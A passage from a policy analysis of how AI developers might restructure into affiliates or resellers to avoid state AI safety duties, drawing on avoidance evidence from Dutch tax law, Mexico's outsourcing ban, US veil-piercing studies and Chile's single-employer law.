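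Dutch law let related companies choose whether to be taxed as one, and some chose to be taxed separately once that saved them money. The state AI laws automatically combine affiliates' revenue but not their computing power, so the Dutch result is more relevant to a training run divided between Lab and Tuner than to a split that moves revenue between affiliates.

### Moving the work to another firm

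The response was much larger in Mexico. Employers there must pay workers 10% of pre-tax profits, so a company with no employees has no profit share to pay. Colonna and Aldeco found manufacturing plants that had outsourced all their workers, and concluded that they did so mainly to avoid profit sharing. Outsourced workers rose from 7% of the manufacturing workforce in 2000 to 21% in 2021, though not all of that was avoidance.

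In 2021 Mexico banned most outsourcing. A company now has to hire the people who do its core work, and some groups had to stop using one subsidiary to employ staff for the others, according to International Tax Review's *Mexico’s labour and tax reform*. *Outsourcing Policy and Worker Outcomes* (Estefan, Gerhard and colleagues, 2026) measured the results using a survey of manufacturers and records linking workers to employers. Outsourcing fell, workers' share of income rose, and employment and output held steady, but firms invested less and more of them closed.

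Profit-sharing payments rose by 109% after Mexico's outsourcing ban, according to labour ministry figures in Mexico Business News' *Profit Sharing Reaches Record High After Outsourcing Prohibition*. Some of that increase probably reflects recovery from the pandemic, because the comparison year was 2020.

The Mexican rule worked without any test of control or motive. An inspector only needed to know whose core business the workers were doing. It helped that the duty was to pay money and that millions of workers would notice if it didn't arrive, whereas a missing safety test might go unnoticed outside the lab.

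Outsourcing can also weaken compliance when nobody intends it to. *The Impact of Franchising on Labor Standards Compliance* (Ji and Weil, 2015) matched federal wage investigations to the ownership of outlets in the 20 largest American fast-food chains. Franchisee-owned outlets were roughly 25 percent more likely to have broken wage law than similar company-owned outlets, and they owed about 50 percent more in back pay.

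Ji and Weil's explanation is that a chain has a national brand to protect. A franchisee that underpays its staff keeps the whole saving, while the damage to the brand falls on every outlet. A reseller of Lab's model has much the same incentive to skip customer checks, because it saves their full cost while Lab's reputation suffers if a customer causes harm. The fast-food comparison is imperfect, though, because investigators don't pick outlets at random and chains may keep the best-run or most profitable locations for themselves.

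### How often courts look through the structure

Legal scholars have counted how often courts pierce the corporate veil. Robert Thompson made the first large US count in *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991). Peter Oh extended it to almost twice as many cases in *Veil-Piercing* (2010), and John Matheson counted only attempts to reach a parent company in *The Modern Law of Corporate Groups* (2009). Scheihing Cuevas and López Cartagena counted single-employer rulings in Chile in *Análisis de la Ley N° 20.760 sobre declaración de un solo empleador* (2019).

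| Count | Cases | Courts looked through the structure |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson | About 1,600 US veil-piercing decisions up to 1985 | 40% |
| Thompson, owner is another company | Part of the same set | 37% |
| Oh | About 2,900 US veil-piercing decisions up to 2006 | Just under 50% |
| Matheson | US decisions on parents and subsidiaries, 1990 to 2008 | About 20% |
| Scheihing Cuevas and López Cartagena | 276 single-employer judgments in the Santiago region, 2014 to 2019 | 39% |

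Matheson's figure is the lowest of the American ones and the most relevant to Parent and Lab. Thompson also found that courts pierced the veil less often for injury claims (31%) than for contract claims (42%), which would matter to the victims of an AI accident. Oh later found little difference between the two.

None of these figures measures the chance that a court would undo a given split. Creditors rarely sue when they are sure to lose, and companies tend to settle when they expect to lose, so the decided cases are mostly the uncertain ones. The studies also cover only decisions that appeared in legal databases.

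Chile's law is a useful comparison because legislators wrote it to stop businesses from dividing themselves. Since July 2014, two or more companies have counted as one employer if they have "common labour direction", which courts infer from signs such as similar products or a common controller. Common ownership alone isn't enough. Companies that a court treats as one employer are jointly liable for everything they owe their workers.

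The practices that led to the law are fairly similar to the ways a developer might evade safety obligations. In Mediabanco's *Ministra Javiera Blanco a nueve meses de vigencia de ley* (2015), the labour minister described groups that kept their profits in a company with few workers, leaving little to share with workers in their other companies. Other groups moved workers to a different company every six months so that nobody qualified for annual leave.

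Workers won 109 of the 276 cases. The court also fined the employer for subterfuge, which requires bad faith, in only 25 (9%). Workers therefore proved that companies were one business more than four times as often as they proved that the employer had disguised this on purpose. Scheihing Cuevas and López Cartagena had to search partly by the term "subterfuge", since the court database had no category for single-employer claims. Their sample probably has more accusations of bad faith than usual, which makes the 9% success rate look even lower. A state that had to prove Parent's motives would face the same difficulty.

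The government reported a much higher success rate for workers. In the law's first nine months, 202 of 233 concluded cases, or 87%, ended in the workers' favour. That total includes settlements, such as one in which five companies controlled by Walmart Chile agreed to count as a single employer. The ministry was promoting its new law, which may explain some of the gap between 87% and 39%, but the gap also suggests that much of the law's effect came from getting companies to settle.

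Timing was the main weakness. In 94% of the judgments, the worker had sued after the job ended. Chilean judges must also wait for a labour inspectorate report before they rule, and Scheihing Cuevas and López Cartagena list the long wait among the law's practical problems. Workers can still collect back pay years later, but a ruling that Lab should have tested a model is much less useful once the model has been in use for two years.

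### What carries over to a few AI developers

The French and Dutch firms were numerous and obscure, and no official was watching any one of them. AI developers are few and famous, which supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's prediction that a bad-faith split would be obvious. But wide press coverage of xAI's mergers and name changes hasn't made clear which company owes its safety duties. Publicity also does little about routes that don't involve a new company, such as an undercounted training run or a reseller contract that keeps Lab from hearing about accidents.

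Being well known does not necessarily make a company more careful, either. Akey and Appel found that the rise in pollution was particularly strong at plants whose parents were publicly traded, although investors and analysts follow those companies closely. They suggest this may be because public companies pay executives more in shares, which rewards taking risks.

An AI developer would also have much more to gain. A Dutch owner could save at most €11,000 a year and had to put up about €20,000 first. If testing and reporting delayed Lab's new model by two weeks, and the model would earn $5 million a week, escaping the duties would be worth $10 million on that release alone. A group the size of Parent can set up a subsidiary for a tiny fraction of that. The Dutch owners acted once it became cheap to set up a new company, which it has always been for an AI developer.

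The effect of small fines is less clear. A group risks little by restructuring if the fines are small, even if a court disregards the new structure, but a group that cares only about money could also break the law and pay the fine. Restructuring makes more sense for a company that wants to avoid the duties and still say truthfully that it follows the law. The large AI developers probably fit that description, because they depend on business customers and governments.

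Developers can also move faster than the courts. Sun Capital's dispute over Scott Brass took eleven years from the company's failure in 2008 to the final appeal ruling. Developers replace their leading models within months, and a group can restructure again while a court is still considering its previous structure.

None of the restructurings at xAI, OpenAI and Inflection is a clear example of a developer changing its structure to avoid a safety duty. The closest is SpaceX's purchase of xAI, which kept xAI's legal liabilities away from SpaceX, but such mergers commonly do this. The documents that would show a motive are private, though, and Yew and colleagues had found little documented avoidance of any kind under the EU's AI Act by mid-2025.

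Companies have also had very little time to respond. California's law has applied for only eleven months, and New York's and most of Illinois's have yet to take effect. Dutch owners took about three years to respond to a tax threshold, and the misreporting in France went unexplained for much longer. Early signs of evasion could include gaps in New York's public list of large developers, or labs moving into new companies in late 2027, just before Illinois's audit duty begins.
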